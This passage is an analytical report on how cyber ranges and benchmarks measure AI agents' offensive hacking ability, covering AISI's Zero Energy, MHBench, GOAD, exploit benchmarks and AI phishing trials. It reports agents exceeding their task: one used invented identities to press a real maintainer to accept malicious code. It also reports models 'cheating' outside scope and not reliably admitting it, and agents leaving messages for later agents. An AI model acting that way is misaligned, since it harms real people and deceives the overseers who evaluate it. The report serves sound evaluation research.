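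Safety is another reason for tests to leave out the entry stage. Many real routes involve deceiving people or using the open internet, and a model that tries them during a test may also target real people or systems. AISI's *Incident Report* describes this happening in July 2026, during a comparison of seven models on two ranges. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks.

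In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs that tested Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the tenth involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI's investigation found no resulting harm.

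Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. A faulty prompt led some to believe that the task had no solution within its intended limits, which may have encouraged them to look elsewhere. But others behaved the same way with correct instructions.

Researchers can prevent this by cutting the range off from the internet, as AISI did for its next major test. The attacker then can't deceive real people, but it also can't look up an employee, buy a leaked password or break into a supplier unless the designers simulate these options.

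### Planted weaknesses and unintended shortcuts

Designers usually plant the weaknesses that an attacker needs. This guarantees at least one route to the goal, so when an attacker fails, it isn't because the network was impossible to break into. It also lets researchers estimate how long a person would take and give credit for partial progress. AISI could report that Opus 4.6 reached an average of 16 out of 32 steps only because the steps were planned.

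On a real network, an attacker doesn't know whether a route exists. Much of the work is deciding which leads to pursue and when to give up, as the FortiGate attacker did when exploits failed against patched systems. Planting a route in a simulated network removes that uncertainty, particularly if the model has been trained on exercises that always have a solution. The model may then be right to keep trying in a test, even where the same persistence would waste money on a real target.

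Counting how many planned steps an agent completes can also underrate successful attacks. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark made up of several ranges, agents found vulnerabilities that were not part of the benchmark. An agent that reached the goal through such a vulnerability might complete very few of the planned steps.

Other unplanned routes are less informative. AISI calls actions outside the scope of a task "cheating", and every model it monitored for cheating in its cyber evaluations attempted it. The models didn't reliably report it when asked. If a model reaches the goal by exploiting a mistake in the test software, its score may overstate its ability to attack a company, although finding the mistake also takes skill.

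Repeated runs may also affect one another. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that one AI model used the progress another model had already made on a system, which saved it time and money. During AISI's July incident, an agent left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents used the accounts and files it left behind. Calculations that treat ten attempts as independent would then be wrong. Researchers need to restore the range to its original state between runs and check that agents can't leave anything outside it.

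### Carnegie Mellon's many networks

Testing on a single range can't show whether a model can attack networks in general or only that design. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built MHBench, a set of 40 networks, to test attacks that have to pass through several machines. Some are modelled on known breaches, including those of the US credit agency Equifax in 2017 and the fuel company Colonial Pipeline in 2021. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a survey of automated security testing, describes ten of the group's environments, with 25 to 50 hosts each. In each, the attacker aims either to copy important data or to gain access to a key machine.

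A simulated network based on a real breach reproduces some of the conditions that investigators reported, such as how machines were connected. It can't reproduce all the software, staff and old accounts of a large company. An AI model that succeeds on the simulated Equifax network can therefore carry out a broadly similar attack, but might not have been able to break into Equifax itself.

The group also developed Incalmo, a program that sits between the AI model and the network. The model chooses a broad task, such as moving to a particular machine, and a specialised agent works out how to do it. Successful attacks using Incalmo took between 12 and 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees. Even a small model, Anthropic's Haiku 3.5, succeeded in most environments with Incalmo.

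These results are for older models, but they still matter for interpreting test scores. *Incalmo* found that the program's way of dividing up the work mattered more than the size of the model. A test with a simple agent may therefore understate what an attacker with better software could do. A test that uses Incalmo may also overstate what the model can do alone, because the model may be unable to attack a network without it.

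*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) tested a newer attacker, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, on eight MHBench networks. The agent received an entry point and a set of objectives but no script. Researchers hide pieces of data called flags on machines to prove that an attacker reached them. The agent captured 67 of 164 flags (41%), including every flag on the small and medium networks.

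The agent had only 60 minutes for each MHBench network, which may explain some of its failures on the larger ones. It also attacked two commercial training ranges from Hack The Box, with no fixed time limit. It solved one completely in 77 minutes and captured 52% of the flags on the other, which had 15 machines. A one-hour limit is suitable for comparing many networks, but most real intrusions last much longer, and a real attacker could often continue after an hour.

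### Active Directory and simulated users

Game of Active Directory (GOAD), a free practice network from the security company Orange Cyberdefense, simulates a company's Active Directory. *PentestJudge* (2025) used a version with five target machines in several domains (groups of computers and accounts managed together) and many common weaknesses. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* compares test networks and describes GOAD as the most similar to a real company's Active Directory in layout and variety of attack routes.

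In *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025), AI agents attacked GOAD starting from inside the network (an assumed breach). GOAD imitates several active users by generating network activity at regular intervals, which an attacker can observe or intercept. These simulated users don't allow a test of deception, because they can't become suspicious of an unusual request or be persuaded by a caller to reset a password.

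GOAD's openness has disadvantages too. Anyone can read about its weaknesses online, so a model may have learned parts of the solution during training. Its maintainers also keep adding vulnerabilities, which makes it hard to list every possible route or compare results from different versions. A private range avoids the first problem, but then other researchers can't easily check the results. Building a large range is expensive, so many teams still use public ones. For example, *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) used GOAD in October 2026.

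The main ranges differ in where the attacker starts and what else is on the network:

| Range | Attacker's start | Size | Users and defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | On the network, without credentials | About 20 hosts | No active defenders |
| MHBench | At a given entry point | From 6 to about 50 hosts | No defenders unless researchers add them |
| GOAD | Assumed breach | 5 target machines | Automated imitation of users |
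| Zero Energy | On a separate machine with network access, without credentials | Three Active Directory systems | Automated endpoint protection, but no users or response team |

At least one benchmark starts the agent outside the internal network. In one part of PACEbench, which *Hackers or Hallucinators?* also describes, the agent must first take over a machine at the network's edge and use it to reach the others. This tests entry through a software flaw, though the designers still have to supply a flaw that works.

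### What happens when someone defends the network

An attacker on an undefended range can scan every machine and try thousands of passwords without consequences, so the results are weak evidence of how well a model can avoid detection. Models also seem to be improving at this more slowly than at other skills. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on short network-attack tasks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but scored 52% for evading detection, compared with the older model's 51%.

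*AgentCyberRange* includes security software on the machines. Its agents sometimes altered their attack code so that the software no longer blocked it, but they also left warning signs. The agents varied a lot between runs and struggled with long attacks after the first break-in.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues gave the network AI defenders that worked at the same time as the attacker. They tried three arrangements: one defender guarding a single machine on an important path, a separate defender for each machine, and one central defender with full control of every machine.

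On two MHBench networks, one with six hosts and one with 30, the most effective arrangement reduced the attacker's share of the flags from 100% to zero. The team also used two private scenarios from a commercial supplier of military and corporate exercises. In a military intelligence scenario, the attacker took over all 16 hosts when they were undefended and none when Opus 4.6 defended them.

The corporate scenario was harder to defend. With a defender, the attacker took three times as long and compromised 45% fewer hosts, or about six of the 13 instead of 11. The claim that defenders reduced attackers' success to between 0% and 55% seems to use the undefended result as its baseline, since six is 55% of 11. Controlling six hosts may well be enough for an attacker to get everything he wants.

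The defender had some advantages that a company's security team often lacks. In the central arrangement, it could immediately change the settings on every machine. The scoring counted only flags and compromised hosts, so a defender lost no points for making a service unusable. Such precautions cost real companies money, as they did when Marks & Spencer shut down its own systems.

Defenders could also do harm through poor judgement. A smaller model, alias2-mini, noticed the attacker in the corporate scenario ten times faster than Opus 4.6. But it failed to change the stolen credentials and locked itself out, and the attacker compromised 11 hosts, as many as with no defender.

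The researchers argue that ranges with AI defenders will remain useful as models improve, because the defender improves along with the attacker. This is plausible, but a new model could improve more at attack than at defence. The researchers' own results show that the two abilities can differ. On MHBench, alias2-mini captured no flags as an attacker but protected them as well as Opus 4.6 did in the arrangements they tested.

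Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which developed alias2-mini, or for the company that supplied the private scenarios, so they have a commercial interest in showing that ordinary ranges have become too easy and that small defensive models work well. Others agree that ordinary ranges have become too easy. RAND also calls for tests with active defenders, and AISI said in April that undefended ranges would soon no longer distinguish the most capable models.

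### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the US security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the range's security design. The range represents a company that does sensitive commercial research, and AISI chose not to plant a route to the goal. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

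The company has separate Active Directory systems for its offices, its IT management and its research. Its protections include single sign-on, a dedicated computer for powerful administrator accounts and endpoint protection. The attacker's objective was to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the main administrator in the research system. The model received no further guidance.

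AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the number of runs, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the typical times and costs:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
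| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated technical problem ended a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run early. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours, the figure in Engadget's headline, and cost about $50.

A model that succeeded 78% of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding twelve times in a row, so the twelve successes don't mean that the model never fails. But they are much stronger evidence of reliability than the three or six successes out of ten on The Last Ones. The two newer models' successes also make GPT-5.6 Sol's failures more informative, because they prove that the network had a route to the goal.

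AISI reports that the models formed hypotheses, tested them and built or repaired their own tools, which it hadn't seen models do on its earlier ranges. A model that had only memorised solutions to public exercises would probably have struggled, because this network had no intended solution.

But "hardened" can describe very different networks. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, yet the same model solved Zero Energy in every completed run. Zero Energy lacked some important protections. AISI had to turn off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that isolates login secrets from the rest of the machine, because it didn't work well in the simulation. The software also lacked the most recent security updates, because AISI used patches from before September 2026.

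The range also had no security team or AI defender to investigate alarms, though its endpoint protection ran automatically. In one of Mandiant's real cases, a team on high alert removed an intruder within two hours, less than half the time the fastest Zero Energy run took. But many companies take days to notice an intruder, which is long enough for a typical run by either model.

In other ways the simulation may have been harder to attack than a real company. It was small and new, without the forgotten accounts and outdated systems that accumulate over years. It also had no cloud services or employees for an attacker to exploit. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC thinks the network may have been more secure than many live ones. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said it was possible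 and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks by themselves. But he warned that the test didn't show that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

Both models ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public versions. A criminal would need to get around those safeguards or wait for an unrestricted model of similar ability. Haigh expects models with published weights, which people can run on their own computers, to reach that level during 2027.

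Zero Energy was also easier to get into than intended. The models started on a Kali Linux machine and should have had to take over the company's externally reachable hosts before they could attack the internal ones. But a mistake in the router's settings let them disguise their connections as internal traffic, so they could reach the protected services and domain controllers immediately. They still had no login credentials, but AISI acknowledges that they in effect started from an assumed breach.

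Because of the mistake, the 23 successful runs don't show whether either model could have got in from outside. A real company's router might have a similar fault, but AISI had not meant to test for one. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation between the networks and to test starting positions outside and inside separately. If the same model attacks the same company from both, the difference in its success rates will show how much harder the attack is when the model has to find its own way in.

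## Which real entry routes the tests cover

Even a range that starts the attacker outside the network, as AISI now plans, omits many of the routes real attackers use. Designers can install a vulnerable server, but they seldom include an employee the model could deceive or a market that sells passwords. Researchers test some of these routes separately by giving models real software flaws to exploit, sending people AI-written phishing emails, and letting AI agents search a live university network for weaknesses.

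### How much of the entry stage a range can represent

Mandiant's shares of identified cases allow a rough estimate of the tests' coverage. The table groups Mandiant's entry routes by what a simulation would need. Voice phishing, email phishing, web compromise and insiders depend on something a person does. Prior compromise, stolen credentials and third-party compromise depend on access obtained elsewhere. A dash means the route has no separate figure.

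| | All cases | Ransomware | Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits | 32% | 27% | 6% |
| Routes through people | 31% | 10% | 52% |
| Inherited or stolen access | 24% | 40% | 33% |
| Brute force | – | 20% | – |
| Other | 13% | 3% | 9% |
| Possible in a range without people or an access market | 32–45% | 47–50% | 6–15% |

The lower figures in the last row count exploits and, for ransomware, brute force. The higher figures also include everything under "Other", which is generous because that category includes ClickFix, where the attacker has to trick somebody. Exploits and brute force were the root cause of 32% of Sophos's cases, a similar result despite a different mix of routes.

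Most designers have built less than these limits allow. In The Last Ones and GOAD, the attacker starts on the network, so neither covers the entry stage. A range that gives the model a foothold can still imitate the position of an attacker who has bought or inherited access. For the 24% of cases where that happened, the test starts at roughly the right point, but it can't show whether the model could have obtained the access itself.

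A route's share of breaches also doesn't measure its difficulty. Suppose attackers try exploits against 3,200 companies and get into 32, and phone 110 companies and get into 11. Exploits would cause almost three times as many breaches, but phoning a company would be ten times as likely to work. So even if exploits cause 32% of breaches, a model that can only exploit software doesn't have 32% of a real attacker's ability. A perfect score on an exploit benchmark also wouldn't mean that the model could get into most companies, because many of them will have patched the flaws.

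### Exploit benchmarks built on real flaws

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents 40 web applications with critical flaws that became public in May and June 2024. An agent succeeded if it achieved any of eight results, such as reading a protected database table, logging in as the administrator or making the site unresponsive. Agents received a short public description of the flaw in the "one-day" setting, but had to find a flaw themselves in the "zero-day" setting.

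The agents ran on GPT-4o and had five attempts at each task. The results section gives best success rates of 13% in the zero-day setting and 25% in the one-day setting, but the introduction gives 13% for the one-day setting. The introduction is probably right, because *CyberEvolver* (2026), which lists published results on the benchmark, has no original one-day figure above 12.5%. One agent did better without the description because it explored and found easier flaws than the ones the researchers had chosen.

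By February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex had scored 90% on the original version of CVE-Bench, apparently with only 34 of the 40 tasks. An audit found problems with how that version judged success, and the developers have since changed it. The vulnerabilities in the tasks had also been public for more than a year and a half, so the model may have read about them during training. Models have clearly improved a great deal, but the rise to 90% probably overstates the improvement.

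CVE-Bench is closer to real initial access than most exploit benchmarks because its targets are web applications, which outsiders can often reach. But it misses the servers that attackers exploited most in Mandiant's 2025 investigations: SAP NetWeaver, Oracle E-Business Suite and Microsoft SharePoint. All three are commercial products, and CVE-Bench includes only free, open-source applications. It also leaves out flaws specific to one platform, such as Windows.

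*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests a narrower skill on many more flaws. Each of its 898 tasks gives an AI agent a program's source code, a description of a real flaw and an input that triggers it. The agent has two hours to turn these into an exploit that runs unauthorised code. It shows that the exploit works by retrieving a secret value, and a second AI agent checks that it used the intended flaw.

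Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks (17%) and GPT-5.5 solved 120 (13%). Both ran without their developers' safeguards, and the software's standard defences were off. Turning those defences on substantially reduced the success rates, but not to zero.

Many of these flaws would not get an attacker into a company. The benchmark includes 193 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which help someone who can already run programs on a machine gain more privileges there. Another 185 are in V8, the part of Chrome and similar browsers that runs JavaScript, and would normally be useful only if a victim opened a malicious page. The remaining 520 are mostly in ordinary open-source programs, and whether an outsider can reach one of these flaws depends on how a company uses the program.

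Success rates also vary between benchmarks that look alike. *ExploitBench* (2026) uses known V8 flaws with all the engine's normal defences on. A model that was not publicly available ran its own code through 18 of the 41 flaws (44%), while public models mostly stalled earlier. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview solved only 21% of the V8 tasks, even with the defences off. The flaws and working conditions differ, so neither percentage describes browser flaws in general. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) has an easier success criterion. An agent needs to produce only a building block of an exploit, such as control over what the kernel writes to memory, and does not have to gain full administrator rights.

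Range designers can use real flaws too. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a simulated network with eleven flaws from the KEV catalog, all of which real attackers have exploited, including well-known ones in Windows file sharing and printing. Companies seldom expose those services to the internet, so these flaws test how an attacker spreads better than how one gets in.

A high score on an exploit benchmark is evidence that a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, given enough time and information. This could leave defenders less time to install a patch. But in the benchmark, the model doesn't have to find a company that runs the vulnerable version, reach the server or avoid detection.

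None of these benchmarks focuses on firewalls or VPN gateways, and public tests of exploits against such devices are hard to find, perhaps partly because their software is usually proprietary. AI may still help attackers exploit them, since one of the espionage groups that Anthropic disrupted in 2026 had used it to find possible zero-days in network appliances.

### AI-written phishing

Researchers can't ethically steal strangers' passwords, so every phishing trial replaces some part of the attack. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested emails on 101 volunteers recruited around universities, who were told to expect targeted marketing emails and randomly split into four groups. In the group sent an ordinary scam email, 12% clicked, compared with 54% for an email by human experts, 54% for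 fully automated AI emails and 56% for AI emails that a person had helped with.

The equal results for AI and the experts are weaker evidence than they look. The AI tool researched each person online and wrote an individual message, whereas the experts wrote one email for their whole group. Each group had only about 25 people, so the margin of error is around 20 percentage points either way. This is precise enough to show that the personalised emails worked better than the scam email, but not that AI matched the experts. The volunteers had also agreed to receive emails suited to their interests, which probably made them more willing to click. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same number of participants and the same rates, so it isn't an independent replication.

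*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, with 7,741 recipients, run as part of a university's phishing-awareness training. Given only an email address, the software searched the web, built a profile of the person and wrote a message, using freely available models on the researchers' own computers. The click rate was 3.9% for generic emails, 10.0% for emails personalised by AI and 24.2% for those personalised by hand.

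Here people did far better than AI, probably because, unlike the experts in the smaller trial, they wrote to each target individually. Czybik and colleagues also made little effort to optimise their prompts, so they regard 10.0% as a conservative estimate of the click rate AI can achieve. But cost matters more to a criminal than click rate. At about $0.03 per email, 1,000 AI-personalised emails would cost $30 and produce about 100 clicks. An attacker writing by hand would need to research and write more than 400 emails to get as many.

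Phishing emails that get more clicks don't always collect more passwords. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) tested emails that imitated internal messages at a large university. With one topical subject, 40 of 227 people clicked on the AI-written version and 22 of 225 clicked on the human-written one. But only 15 of the first group and 12 of the second went on to enter data, a difference that could easily be chance. With a more common phishing subject, only three of 444 people clicked on either version, so the subject mattered much more than who wrote the email.

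Other studies are further from a real attack on an organisation. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed 180 US workers emails that the workers knew were simulated phishing, and asked what they would do. With each extra level of workplace detail, the odds of a worker saying they would open the link rose by 28%. Wrong or out-of-place details made workers suspicious. These answers help explain why personalised emails work, but people may behave differently with a full inbox and no warning. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) sent real emails to 108 older volunteers, but its results are more relevant to consumer fraud than to entry into organisations.

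The trials are good evidence that AI can cheaply write emails that attract more clicks than generic phishing. None followed the attack through to a working foothold, so they don't show how often MFA or endpoint protection would have stopped it.

### AI voice calls

Voice phishing starts more of Mandiant's cases than email phishing, but researchers have tested it much less. Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, built a system that phones people and holds a conversation. They paid 240 people to play a secretary at an invented company. Each took three calls, one of which was an attack. The AI caller might pose as an IT specialist asking for the secretary's password, a personnel officer asking for a social security number, or the head of another company asking for the chief executive's direct number.

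Overall, 52% of the volunteers gave the caller what it asked for. The rate was 77% among those told only to be professional and 33% among those told that the company had suffered similar attacks. Passwords matter most for initial access, and the researchers' list of failed calls implies that 35 of the 80 people asked for a password (44%) gave it away, including six of the 20 given the strongest warning.

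The secrets were fictitious, so the volunteers lost nothing by disclosing them, and their role was to help callers. A real secretary may also know the IT staff. Of the 116 people who didn't disclose the information, 48 put the caller off, for example by suggesting an email or a transfer to a colleague. In many of the most damaging real calls, the attacker instead poses as an employee and asks a help desk to reset an account.

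The system ran on GPT-4 Turbo, and newer models would probably be more convincing. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) is more recent, but its participants only judged recorded voices. The evidence from live calls therefore supports only the claim that AI in 2024 could get secrets out of many people in a role-play. It doesn't give a success rate against real help desks.

### AI agents on a live university network

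In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several AI agents look for weaknesses in a university's computer science networks, which contained about 8,000 machines. They also built their own agent, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns tasks to other agents, sometimes eight at once, and a component checks their findings before submitting them.

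Participants scored points for the severity and technical difficulty of the weaknesses they found:

| Participant | Score | Valid findings | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 111.4 | 13 of 13 | – |
| ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 95.2 | 9 of 11 | $59 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 53.2 | 6 of 11 | $18 |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-5 | 38.6 | 4 of 7 | – |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 25.4 | 3 of 3 | – |

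ARTEMIS with a mix of models came second, beating nine of the ten professionals, but it cost about as much as a professional. The study's summary compares ARTEMIS at $18 an hour with a professional at $60, but the $18 version beat only half of the professionals.

The agents made mistakes that a person would easily have avoided. ARTEMIS once reported logging in with a default password when the website had only sent it back to the login page. It also missed a serious weakness in a graphical remote-control page that eight of the professionals found. But it got into an old server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers would not open its login page.

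Participants received a student-level account, so they didn't have to obtain a first login. The rules prohibited phishing. IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. The scoring rewarded difficult exploits, whereas a real attacker would usually prefer an easy one. The top-ranked professional had studied the network before the test began.

The study is evidence that agents using mid-2025 models could find and exploit real weaknesses on a large, untidy network about as productively as many professionals. It didn't measure complete attacks, because nobody had to reach a particular goal or stay hidden.

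### Coverage of each route

The table lists the main entry routes and the tests that cover them. Unless the table cites another source, the breach evidence for each route is its share of identified cases in 2025, as reported by Mandiant.

| Real route | Breach evidence | Coverage in ranges | Coverage in other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited application server | Part of the 32% for exploits; the three most exploited flaws | Partial, as in PACEbench, where the agent starts outside | Zhu and colleagues: open-source web applications; Lin and colleagues: live servers |
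| Exploited edge device | Part of the 32% for exploits; one firewall flaw in 35 of 52 Sophos cases | No reported test | No public benchmark found above |
| Stolen credential | 9%; credentials of unknown origin in 42% of Sophos cases | Models steal credentials after the start, but can't buy leaked ones | Lin and colleagues: an account supplied, and weak passwords to find |
| Phishing | 6%; 16% in Verizon's data | None; GOAD's simulated users can't be deceived | Czybik and colleagues and Heiding and colleagues: clicks |
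| Voice phishing | 11%; 23% in cloud cases | None | Figueiredo and colleagues: role-play |
| Prior compromise | 10%; 30% in ransomware cases | An assumed-breach start imitates the result | None |
| Supplier or token compromise | 5%; 17% in cloud cases | No reported test | None by design |
| Insider | 6% | A start with an employee's account imitates part of it | Lin and colleagues: a student's account imitates part of it |

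The tests cover exploited application servers best, although they use different products from the ones attackers exploited most. The closest thing to a test of supplier compromise was accidental. During AISI's July incident, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project, but one attempt isn't enough to estimate a success rate.

Insiders are difficult to simulate. A test that gives a model an employee's account leaves out the job application and the months of work that made the North Korean IT workers' access look legitimate.

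### Whether range results overstate or understate real attacks

One view is that ranges overstate what AI can do to real organisations because they leave out the obstacles that stop many attackers. Lin and colleagues make a similar argument about tests based on puzzles or isolated flaws, which lack the scale and noise of a live network, and their results support it. Incalmo had succeeded in most of Carnegie Mellon's simulated networks, but on the live university network in Lin and colleagues' test, it got stuck early and found nothing. On Cybench, a set of security puzzles, GPT-5 scored 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a simpler agent. On the live network, it scored 53.2 points with ARTEMIS and 19.4 with CyAgent.

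So a test can hide differences that matter a lot in practice. But this evidence is about finding a way through a large network, and doesn't prove that the missing entry stage is the hardest part. Leaving entry out of a test matters less if enough companies are as easy to get into as the FortiGate attacker's targets were.

On the opposite view, starting inside the network is realistic because access is cheap. An attacker who can buy a VPN login for about $700 doesn't need a model that can phish. If the attack succeeded at three out of ten companies, the attacker would spend about $2,300 on access per success, far less than the median ransom of $139,875 in Verizon's data. Prior compromise and stolen credentials together started 40% of Mandiant's identified ransomware cases, so many ransomware attackers begin with access that someone else obtained.

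This argument is strong for criminals who will attack almost anyone, but weaker for a spy who wants one particular company's files, because access to that company may not be for sale. A purchased login may also no longer work, or may give fewer rights than advertised. A purchased login also differs from the foothold on The Last Ones, which comes without an account.

Ranges may even understate what attackers can do when they can choose among many victims. A range gives the model one network, and the test ends if the model fails there, whereas a real attacker can try another company. If an attack has a 3% chance of success at each company and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 companies has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The attempts may not be independent, since companies share warnings and a failed attack can expose the attacker's methods. But the FortiGate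 attacker did move on to easier targets when exploits failed, and the agent in CVE-Bench that found easier flaws for itself benefited from a similar freedom to choose.

The chance at any one company is 3% in both cases, so a model can be a serious danger to companies in general while posing little danger to a particular well-defended one. A range can show how often a model reaches its goal from a given foothold, on a given type of network and against given defences. This is useful for judging the threat from ransomware groups that buy access. It is much less useful for judging theft from cloud services, where people were involved in 52% of identified entries and an attacker may not need to move to a second machine.

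Multiplying a phishing click rate by a cyber range score doesn't give an attack's overall chance of success, because a click doesn't always give the attacker access and an attacker can email many employees. To measure that chance, researchers would have to follow a single attack from the first email to the stolen data, on a network whose users can make mistakes and raise the alarm.
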